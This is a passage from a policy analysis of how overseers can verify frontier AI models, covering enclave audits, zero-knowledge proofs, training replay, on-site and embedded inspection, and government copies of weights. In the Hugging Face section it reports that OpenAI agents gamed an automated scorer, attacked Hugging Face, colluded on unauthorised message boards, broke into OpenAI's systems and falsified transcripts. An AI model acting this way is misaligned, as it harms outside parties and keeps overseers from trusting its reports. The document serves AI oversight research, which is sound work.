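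The overseer compares the hash of the weights with the one in the register, and the hashes of the software with the ones it expects. It also needs to know what the software does. If anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash, experts can read that code to find out. Otherwise the overseer knows only that some fixed program ran.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version on Amazon's cloud. They used a small Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. Amazon's enclaves run on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so the researchers also measured the same processors without an enclave, and an AI chip running the uncompressed model:

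| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| AI chip without enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. Using an enclave more than doubled the cost, mainly because it required renting a larger machine, and most of the remaining difference came from using ordinary processors. Producing a million tokens of answers would take more than six days in the enclave, compared with about 80 minutes on the AI chip.

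But those million tokens would cost only $58, a negligible amount for a frontier developer. Limited memory was a more serious obstacle, because the researchers had to test a compressed copy of even this small model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished version on AI chips with built-in enclaves could cost as little as five times the price of ordinary use.

Compressing a model changes its hash, so they also designed a way to link the two versions. The developer compresses the model inside an enclave, which signs a record connecting the full model's hash to the compressed model's. This proves where the compressed copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge, partly because of the compression, so an overseer who tested only that copy could underestimate what the full model can do.

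### Google's double-blind test

Keeping test questions secret is one of the better reasons for an overseer to want its own copy of the weights. If evaluators send their questions to a developer's server, the developer can read them, and even an honest developer might accidentally include them in the training data for its next model. An enclave can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluators.

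*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google had tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI tests. No model had seen these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

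The software came from OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops tools for working with confidential data. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. One party starts an enclave on an AI chip. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
2. Both parties check the signed record of the software inside.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted.
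4. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties have agreed on, and shuts down.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

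The code review is difficult because each party's code may contain trade secrets, but any code the developer hid might copy the questions and send them out. OpenMined's software therefore lets a party black out a section of its code only if every operation in it is on an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

The pilot didn't fully meet this standard. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Gemini's code because some of it used Google's own methods, which would have taken too much engineering to replace with open ones. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google about both that record and the code it couldn't inspect.

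Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google or OpenMined, are open about these limits. Their report gives no test scores, and its figure of less than 5 per cent for the extra computing comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements in the pilot. The pilot does show that a large developer and an outside evaluator can agree to put real secrets into the same enclave. In an earlier trial, in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only the 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both of which were public.

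Scale is the larger problem. The pilot ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a 2-terabyte model alone would fill 25 of these chips, and all the connections between them would need protection too. In January 2026, before the pilot, Brundage and colleagues wrote that confidential evaluation needed significant efficiency gains before it would be viable for frontier models. The pilot's success with one small model doesn't show that those gains have been made.

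Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A registration scheme could reduce this work by giving every developer the same contract and the same published test program.

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's CAISI. They will study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, for instance for national security. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards, and the announcement doesn't report any results. OpenMined doesn't list CAISI among the participants in the Gemini pilot.

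This research could eventually let officials run classified tests without bringing a copy of the model inside their own network. They would instead send the classified questions to a protected machine outside that network. That would take a great deal of trust in enclaves, and security officials might well refuse.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip maker

An overseer who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for that trust by relying on mathematics. The developer runs the test on its own machines and produces a proof that the weights behind its registered commitment gave the stated score. The overseer can check the proof without seeing any of the weights.

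It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without seeing the numbers in it. One common approach turns the calculation into algebra:

1. The developer writes every step of the calculation as an equation, such as weight × input = output. For a large language model, even one short answer takes billions of equations.
2. It combines the equations into a claim that two polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x + 2, are identical. If any step is wrong, they will differ.
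3. After the developer has committed to both polynomials, the checking software picks a random value of x, and the developer has to prove that the two agree there.

Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of values, no more than their highest power of x. Suppose that the highest power is one billion and the software chooses from 10⁷⁶ possible values. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most:

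10⁹ ÷ 10⁷⁶ = 10⁻⁶⁷

The developer also mixes random numbers into the polynomials, so that their values at x don't reveal anything about the weights.

In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with fixed, private weights had achieved a stated score on a public test. These proofs take a long time to produce. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as running the model, proving the million tokens that their AI chip could produce in 80 minutes would take about 57 days. Zero-knowledge proofs may be more practical for much smaller models, such as the filters that screen users' requests.

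These proofs also protect only the developer's secrets. The developer does the calculation, so it has to see the overseer's test questions. An enclave can keep those questions secret. With a proof, the overseer could reveal the questions after the developer has filed its commitment, when it is too late to retrain that model to pass. But the developer could train its next model on them, so the overseer would need new questions for each model.

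### Checking how a developer trained a model

None of this shows whether the developer used the training data and computing power it declared. Inspectors can check those claims by repeating small parts of the training. Scher and Thiergart describe this method, which builds on Shavit's work on detecting undeclared training.

Training happens in many small steps, each of which uses a batch of data to adjust the weights. Anyone who has the weights at one point, the next batches of data and the settings can calculate what the weights should be a little later. The check works as follows:

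1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and files a hash of each saved version, known as a checkpoint.
2. It keeps a training transcript, which lists the data in order, the settings and the starting points for any random numbers.
3. After training, inspectors choose some segments at random.
4. For each segment, they load the opening checkpoint, confirm its hash, repeat the training and compare the result with the closing checkpoint.

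Take a model with 100 billion weights that needed 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and divide its training into 10,000 equal segments. Repeating 100 of them takes 1 per cent of the original computing, or about 83,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $170,000. If the developer has lied about 500 segments, the chance of catching at least one is about 99 per cent:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

If it has lied about only ten segments, the chance is less than 10 per cent:

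1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Repeating segments is therefore a good way to check claims about most of the training, such as the total computing power or the main sources of data, but it is unlikely to find a backdoor that somebody planted in a few segments. The developer also has to store all the checkpoints until the inspectors choose which segments to repeat. At 200 gigabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would take 2 petabytes.

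A developer might start with a model it had already trained in secret and declare only the later training. To prevent this, a scheme can require training to start from random weights generated from a known number, called a seed. Inspectors can use the same seed to generate the starting weights themselves.

This check requires more disclosure than a hash or a zero-knowledge proof, because somebody has to load the real weights and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. The staff might live on site and have little outside contact. The overseer wouldn't keep a copy of the weights, but the developer would have to send some checkpoints to machines it didn't fully control.

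Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be impossible to rule out that another transcript could have led to the same final weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved the related problem of detecting code and data that a developer has designed specifically to fool inspectors.

### When honest calculations don't match

Even if the developer has been completely honest, the repeated training may not reproduce the closing checkpoint exactly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

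- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum rounds to 100 and so does the second, so the total is 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the small numbers make 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

AI chips keep more digits than this, but they divide each sum among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can vary between runs. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but later steps can make them larger.

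Inspectors can't use hashes to compare results like these, because any difference produces a completely different hash. They have to compare the weights themselves and allow small differences, which gives a dishonest developer a little room to hide changes. They could instead require the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but this may slow training and may work only if the inspectors use the same type of chip.

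### Is it the model that customers get?

A company could register and test one model but serve another. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues would also run the public service inside enclaves. The enclave checks the model's hash when it loads the weights, and sends each answer with a signed record that links the model, its audit score, the user's prompt and the answer. Users could then confirm that they were using the audited model. However, the company would have to put every server that runs the model inside an enclave, including for models that need dozens of chips.

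A much cheaper option is for the overseer to repeat the original tests on the public product. Scher and Thiergart think a scheme could start doing this in under a year, though they are unsure how well it would work against a developer trying to cheat. The developer might recognise the overseer's account or questions and send those requests to the registered model, so the overseer would need to use ordinary customer accounts and new questions.

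Chance also makes the results hard to compare. In the *Attestable Audits* experiment, the same compressed model scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 per cent on 500 general-knowledge questions in each of three set-ups. The scores differed because of randomness in how language models choose their words. If a product scores three points lower than the registered model did, the developer may have changed the model, or the gap may be due to chance. The overseer could ask several thousand questions, or use a more sensitive measure than an average score. Brundage and colleagues report that new fingerprinting techniques may detect significant changes to the weights through queries alone, but that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

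The developer could also record a random sample of its customers' prompts and answers, for inspectors to check against the registered model in a secure data centre. Rounding is a problem here too. If the model gives the next word "safe" a probability of 0.5001 and "secure" 0.4999, a small rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then change. Inspectors who compared answers word for word would therefore accuse honest companies.

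A better method is to give the registered model the prompt and the answer the customer received, and calculate the probability it assigns to each word given the text before it. For an honest company, these probabilities should be close to the ones it recorded throughout the answer. If the company served a very different model, the two sets should differ repeatedly. A lightly fine-tuned model might differ on only a few subjects, though, and a random sample could easily miss those. The records would also contain customers' private conversations, so the inspectors would have to protect them.

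### How close these methods are to use

Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon governments could use many methods, including the time needed to design each one and put it into use. They rated a method's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, "medium" if it needed some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year, and "low" if it would be very difficult technically or politically.

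| Method | Feasibility | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping transcripts of training | High | Under 1 year |
| Repeating tests on the public product | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Secure audit trail of changes to a model | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Matching hashes from training, testing and use inside enclaves | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Running outside tests inside enclaves | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Repeating parts of the training | Medium | 1–5 years |
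| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures, which assume that governments act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments have not shown that urgency. But Scher and Thiergart were designing for a harder case than a national register. They wanted the United States and China to be able to check on each other, with each expecting the other to use the full resources of a state to cheat. A government that registers companies on its own territory can fine them and question their staff, so it may be able to use a method that wouldn't satisfy a rival power.

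The Gemini announcement is dated 21 months after the review, so the estimate of one to four years for tests inside enclaves looks reasonable so far. But the pilot doesn't show that the hardware would withstand a determined attack.

No single method is reliable enough, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for several months. Each layer, if fully developed, could confirm compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six.

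| Layer | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which models, data and code the chips use, from records that the chips make themselves | Security flaws, and some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips matches the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' physical activity, such as their power use, with some of the work repeated as a check | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
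| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation that questions or inconsistent answers might reveal | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Any violation that spies, hacking or intercepted messages might reveal | More hostile, and hard for other countries to confirm |

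Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Ordinary engineering can also confuse an inspector who relies on the sensors. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a developer might honestly declare 10²⁵ operations for a run that used 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who measured only physical activity would find a third of that activity unexplained.

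The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. A national regulator could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers almost immediately, and it could ask them about things that don't appear in any hash, including models the company never declared. It seems sensible to begin there and add the technical checks as they become reliable.

### What the proofs assume

Trusting an enclave's signature means trusting the company that made the chip. If the secret numbers inside a chip leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, somebody could sign false records that look genuine. Researchers have published successful attacks on commercial enclaves and on early methods for proving how a model was trained. Scher and Thiergart add that NVIDIA didn't design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks. This matters if a developer owns the data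 centre, because the developer's staff can work on the machines in private. The overseer could reduce that risk by requiring the developer to use another company's cloud.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which signature to trust. This makes cheating harder but leaks more likely, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the weights or the test questions. Developers will probably worry more about leaks, while overseers will probably worry more about cheating.

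All the methods also depend on what the developer chooses to put into them. A developer could register and test a weak model, serve it to customers and keep a stronger one for itself, and all the hashes would still match. A training transcript can show that the developer used a particular text file, but not where the text came from or whether another company's model wrote it.

A developer can mislead people with true results. Trask and colleagues cite an AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best one. If 27 equally good models each took a test of 500 questions, chance alone would typically put the best about four points above the average. The company could attach a valid proof to the best score. A register could require developers to record every attempt in a public log, but they could still practise on similar questions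 first.

Finally, somebody has to choose a suitable test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. Better enclaves won't solve this, and Scher and Thiergart regard effective testing as a long-term scientific problem, whereas they see secure testing as a set of fairly narrow technical ones.

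An enclave could have signed an accurate record that one of Che and colleagues' models did no better than guessing on dangerous biology, even though a little retraining would have restored most of the knowledge. An enclave could also run that retraining if the developer and the evaluator approved the code in advance. But evaluators often choose their next experiment only after seeing the last result, and each new experiment would need its own approval.

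## Can inspection at the developer's premises replace a copy?

Inspectors at the developer's offices can run nearly every test that someone with a copy of the weights could, and can choose each experiment after seeing the last result. They can also read company records and question staff, which a copy doesn't allow. But they depend on the developer for the machines, the data and often permission to publish. In the arrangements they made in 2026, AI companies kept most of these decisions for themselves.

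### How an inspection works

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a registered model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer loads the model on a supervised computer with no outside connection, and the inspector compares the file's hash with the one on the register. The inspector then uses tools approved by the developer to question the model, read its activations and perhaps fine-tune it. The computer logs every operation. The developer checks any results for secrets before they leave the building.

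Strictly limiting how much data inspectors can take off the premises protects the weights well. At 10 megabytes a day, or several thousand pages of text, smuggling out a 2-terabyte model would take nearly 550 years. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an inspector can remember the main idea behind a new training method.

OpenAI tried a form of on-site inspection from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well the company monitored its own agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that both researchers had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

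The developer has a chance to influence the outcome at nearly every step:

| Step | Who usually controls it | How the developer could influence the result | What would limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | Both sides, by negotiation | Exclude an awkward model or period | The overseer sets the questions |
| Choosing inspectors | The developer approves them | Reject likely critics | Objections only on stated grounds, such as security |
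| Loading the model | The developer | Load a different version | A hash on the register |
| Approving tools | The developer | Delay or refuse a revealing test | A list of tools agreed in advance |
| Running queries | The inspector, while the developer keeps the log | Learn the test questions | A secure enclave, or new questions each time |
| Finding records | The developer | Leave out damaging ones | The inspector designs the search and checks samples |
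| Interviewing staff | The developer often selects them | Offer only well-prepared employees | The inspector chooses from a full staff list |
| Exporting results | The developer | Remove evidence as confidential | The overseer gets the full version |

Most of the remedies need a law or a binding contract. Without one, an inspector can ask for the full staff list but can't insist on it.

### Four levels of assurance

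An inspection can last three weeks or several years, and readers of the result need to know how long it took. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They estimate the costs only loosely.

| Level | Time | What auditors examine | What they might conclude | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through queries to several versions, with its reasoning and some internal documents | They found no sign that it reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undeclared models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
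| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems, with grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records and interviews across departments | They reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, with white-box access, plus training data, internal messages about safety and any relevant employee | The company has no undeclared training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
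| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced visits by several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than fraud. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. Brundage and colleagues still recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest company on New York's register 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue.

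None of the four levels requires the auditor to take a copy of the weights. Even AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues designed with agreements between the United States and China in mind, requires only the ability to inspect them. This supports the view that inspection can replace a copy, but so far only in theory. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the two upper levels infeasible, and thought they might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

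### Why records and staff can matter more than the weights

An audit can accurately assess one model and still give a wrong picture of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a developer might run a well-guarded public product alongside an internal research model with far wider permissions. The public model's weights would not reveal the internal model to an overseer, but the company's computing records might.

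Records also show how a company made its decisions. If its policy forbids release until a model passes a test, the release checklist and internal messages may show that a manager waived the test. Interviews help inspectors judge how far to trust these documents, because staff can explain who wrote them and under what pressure.

METR relied on this kind of evidence in October 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic answered written questions, let METR interview key employees and supplied internal documents, including an unredacted critique of the report by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

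Interviews work only if employees feel safe giving honest answers. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A scheme that relies on interviews should therefore give employees who answer an inspector's questions the same protection as whistleblowers.

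### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented example of on-site inspection followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The original plan was for a two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it added 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files.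 They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

To find out how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The check is clever because anyone hiding an agent would have had to remove it from both sets of records. But both sets came from OpenAI, and the investigators couldn't search its systems themselves.

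They concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of them impossible because of faults in the test. Many agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and at most secondarily to steal the answers.

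The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. All the cases they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An honest company may therefore give inspectors false records if its advanced models have altered them.

A good deal remained unchecked:

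- The investigators couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.
- It also left out the agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

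The investigators were also short of time. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had AI agents read most of them. The agents made mistakes, and some went unnoticed for a while. The agents were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the attackers, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

A government copy of the unreleased model would have let the investigators rerun it in similar conditions after OpenAI locked it away. But OpenAI could have unlocked it for them on its own machines, and a legal power to order this would have worked as well as a copy, as long as the file still existed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. A copy wouldn't have filled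 the other gaps in the investigation, which came from its narrow scope and a shortage of human readers.

### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to host "embedded" evaluators, a more permanent arrangement than a six-day visit. These evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

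The White House accord of 29 September added a broader commitment, quoted by CNBC, that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and a company could satisfy that clause with anything from a brief test over an API to a permanent team in its offices.

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture could hamper white-box work, since it is hard to interpret a model's activations without knowing how its layers fit together. Anthropic's other evaluators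 have less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, according to the announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

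The individual agreements are narrower than this suggests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Apollo's team of six has four months, but its contact with staff is restricted. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

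NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares the programme unfavourably with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fairly, it seems, that the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but that this isn't what Altman promised.

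Even Anthropic's arrangement is small for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, and six weeks at OpenAI can't provide that. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, so roughly quarterly outside scrutiny looks possible, at least for part of a company's work.

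### The Huawei precedent

Britain has much longer experience of inspecting a company's secrets under supervision. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. The staff held British security clearances, and from 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior official from the intelligence agency GCHQ supervised their work.

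The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code and found serious faults in it. The oversight board's 2019 report describes 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common security library, in one piece of mobile network software. The copies came from four versions, so engineers who fixed a flaw in one could easily miss it in another. British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than to interference by the Chinese state.

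The inspectors also had trouble showing that they had read the right code. A build process turns the source code that programmers write into the binary code that machines run. Huawei's build process was so complicated that the centre couldn't reliably reproduce the binary code that Huawei supplied to the networks. The centre might therefore have inspected a different program from the one British customers used.

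This part of the job is easier with weights, because inspectors can examine the same file that the servers load and confirm the match by comparing hashes. But the software around a model is more like Huawei's code. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a company changes a filter, a hidden instruction or the tools a model can use, and an earlier audit no longer describes the product. Inspectors would need to keep checking the whole system after their first visit.

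By 2019 the board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. In July 2020, after American sanctions disrupted the company's supply of chips, the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year. Inspection gave officials detailed evidence of the faults, but it couldn't make Huawei repair them.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

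Huawei paid for the inspection centre that criticised it, so an auditor can criticise a company that pays it. But the centre's inspectors answered to a government board that published the results, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence every year, while AI evaluators have no equivalent protection yet.

METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, although OpenAI supplies the computing, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic, however, will pay Faculty, a part of the consulting firm Accenture, for its embedded work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a number of evaluators have signed an open letter against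 such ties. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are unsettled and says it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

An evaluator that refuses fees still isn't fully independent, because the company controls access. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A regulator that could order an inspection would remove much of this pressure. It could also charge every registered developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. New York already charges developers for the cost of its regulator, and at AAL-3 Brundage and colleagues would require payment from a source other than the audited company.

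Companies usually choose their auditors too, as Illinois will allow from 2028. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for objecting to someone, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give its subject the final say on so much of what it covers. Experts are also scarce, and people move between working on oversight and working for developers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who argued for regulating companies instead of models, works at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period before auditors can make such moves.

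Two California bills would have given the state control over who could act as an AI auditor. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Because the private bodies might compete for customers by being lenient, the attorney general could have withdrawn their approval. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law, and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill became law in 2025. Both would have let developers choose any auditor on the approved list, so whoever runs a register would have to assign auditors to stop developers from shopping for a friendly one.

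The sharpest disputes have been over what evaluators can publish. Reuters reported that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over this, despite their pledges. Anthropic said the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

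Later agreements partly support this. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Apollo says OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If that rule had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, the public would have learned very little about the model behind most of the attack.

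Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act but isn't a regulator. A registration scheme could require auditors to send the same unredacted report to the overseer. The government would then see any evidence of danger, and the company could still keep its trade secrets from the public.

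## What are the risks and uses of a copy held by someone else?

A government with its own copy of a model can test it for as long as it likes without the developer watching, and still has the model if the developer deletes it or goes bankrupt. But the copy gives thieves a second place to steal the model from. The leading developers probably can't keep out the best state hackers, and governments have lost very sensitive files too. An encrypted deposit would keep some of the benefits at much less risk, because nobody could run the model until several parties agreed to unlock it.

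### The case for surrender

Few people have argued publicly that an overseer should keep a copy of the weights. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post that gives its author's own views, comes fairly close. The author welcomes S. 2938, the Senate bill that would let the Energy Department request weights, because developers would have to disclose "essentially all information" about their most advanced systems before deployment. The author would like this duty to start earlier, before training or internal use. These are good reasons to let officials see a great deal, but they don't explain why officials should keep a copy.

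The better reasons for an overseer to hold a copy come from the weaknesses of on-site inspection. The developer can learn from its logs what the test questions are and which faults the inspectors suspect. An overseer that runs its own copy can keep both secret. It can also follow up a surprising result immediately, without waiting for the developer to approve new code. Intelligence agencies know things about real attackers that they would never load onto a company's server, but they might use that knowledge in a test on their own machines.

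With a copy, officials could also retest a model years later using better methods. In the British sandbagging game, fine-tuning exposed one of the models only after the auditors had run out of time. Retesting would be especially useful if the old model had written training data for newer ones, because officials who found a fault in the old model would know what to look for in the newer ones.

A copy held by someone else could also preserve evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack never got to question the main model involved, but OpenAI still had the file. If a developer goes bankrupt, a court-appointed trustee might sell the weights or stop paying for storage, and there might be no staff left to carry out a legal duty to preserve them. A copy is cheap to keep. At $25 per terabyte a month, storing a 2-terabyte model would cost $600 a year.

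Finally, officials with their own copy could keep testing the model after publishing a harsh report. They wouldn't have to worry, as the Hugging Face investigators did, that the report might keep them from being invited back.

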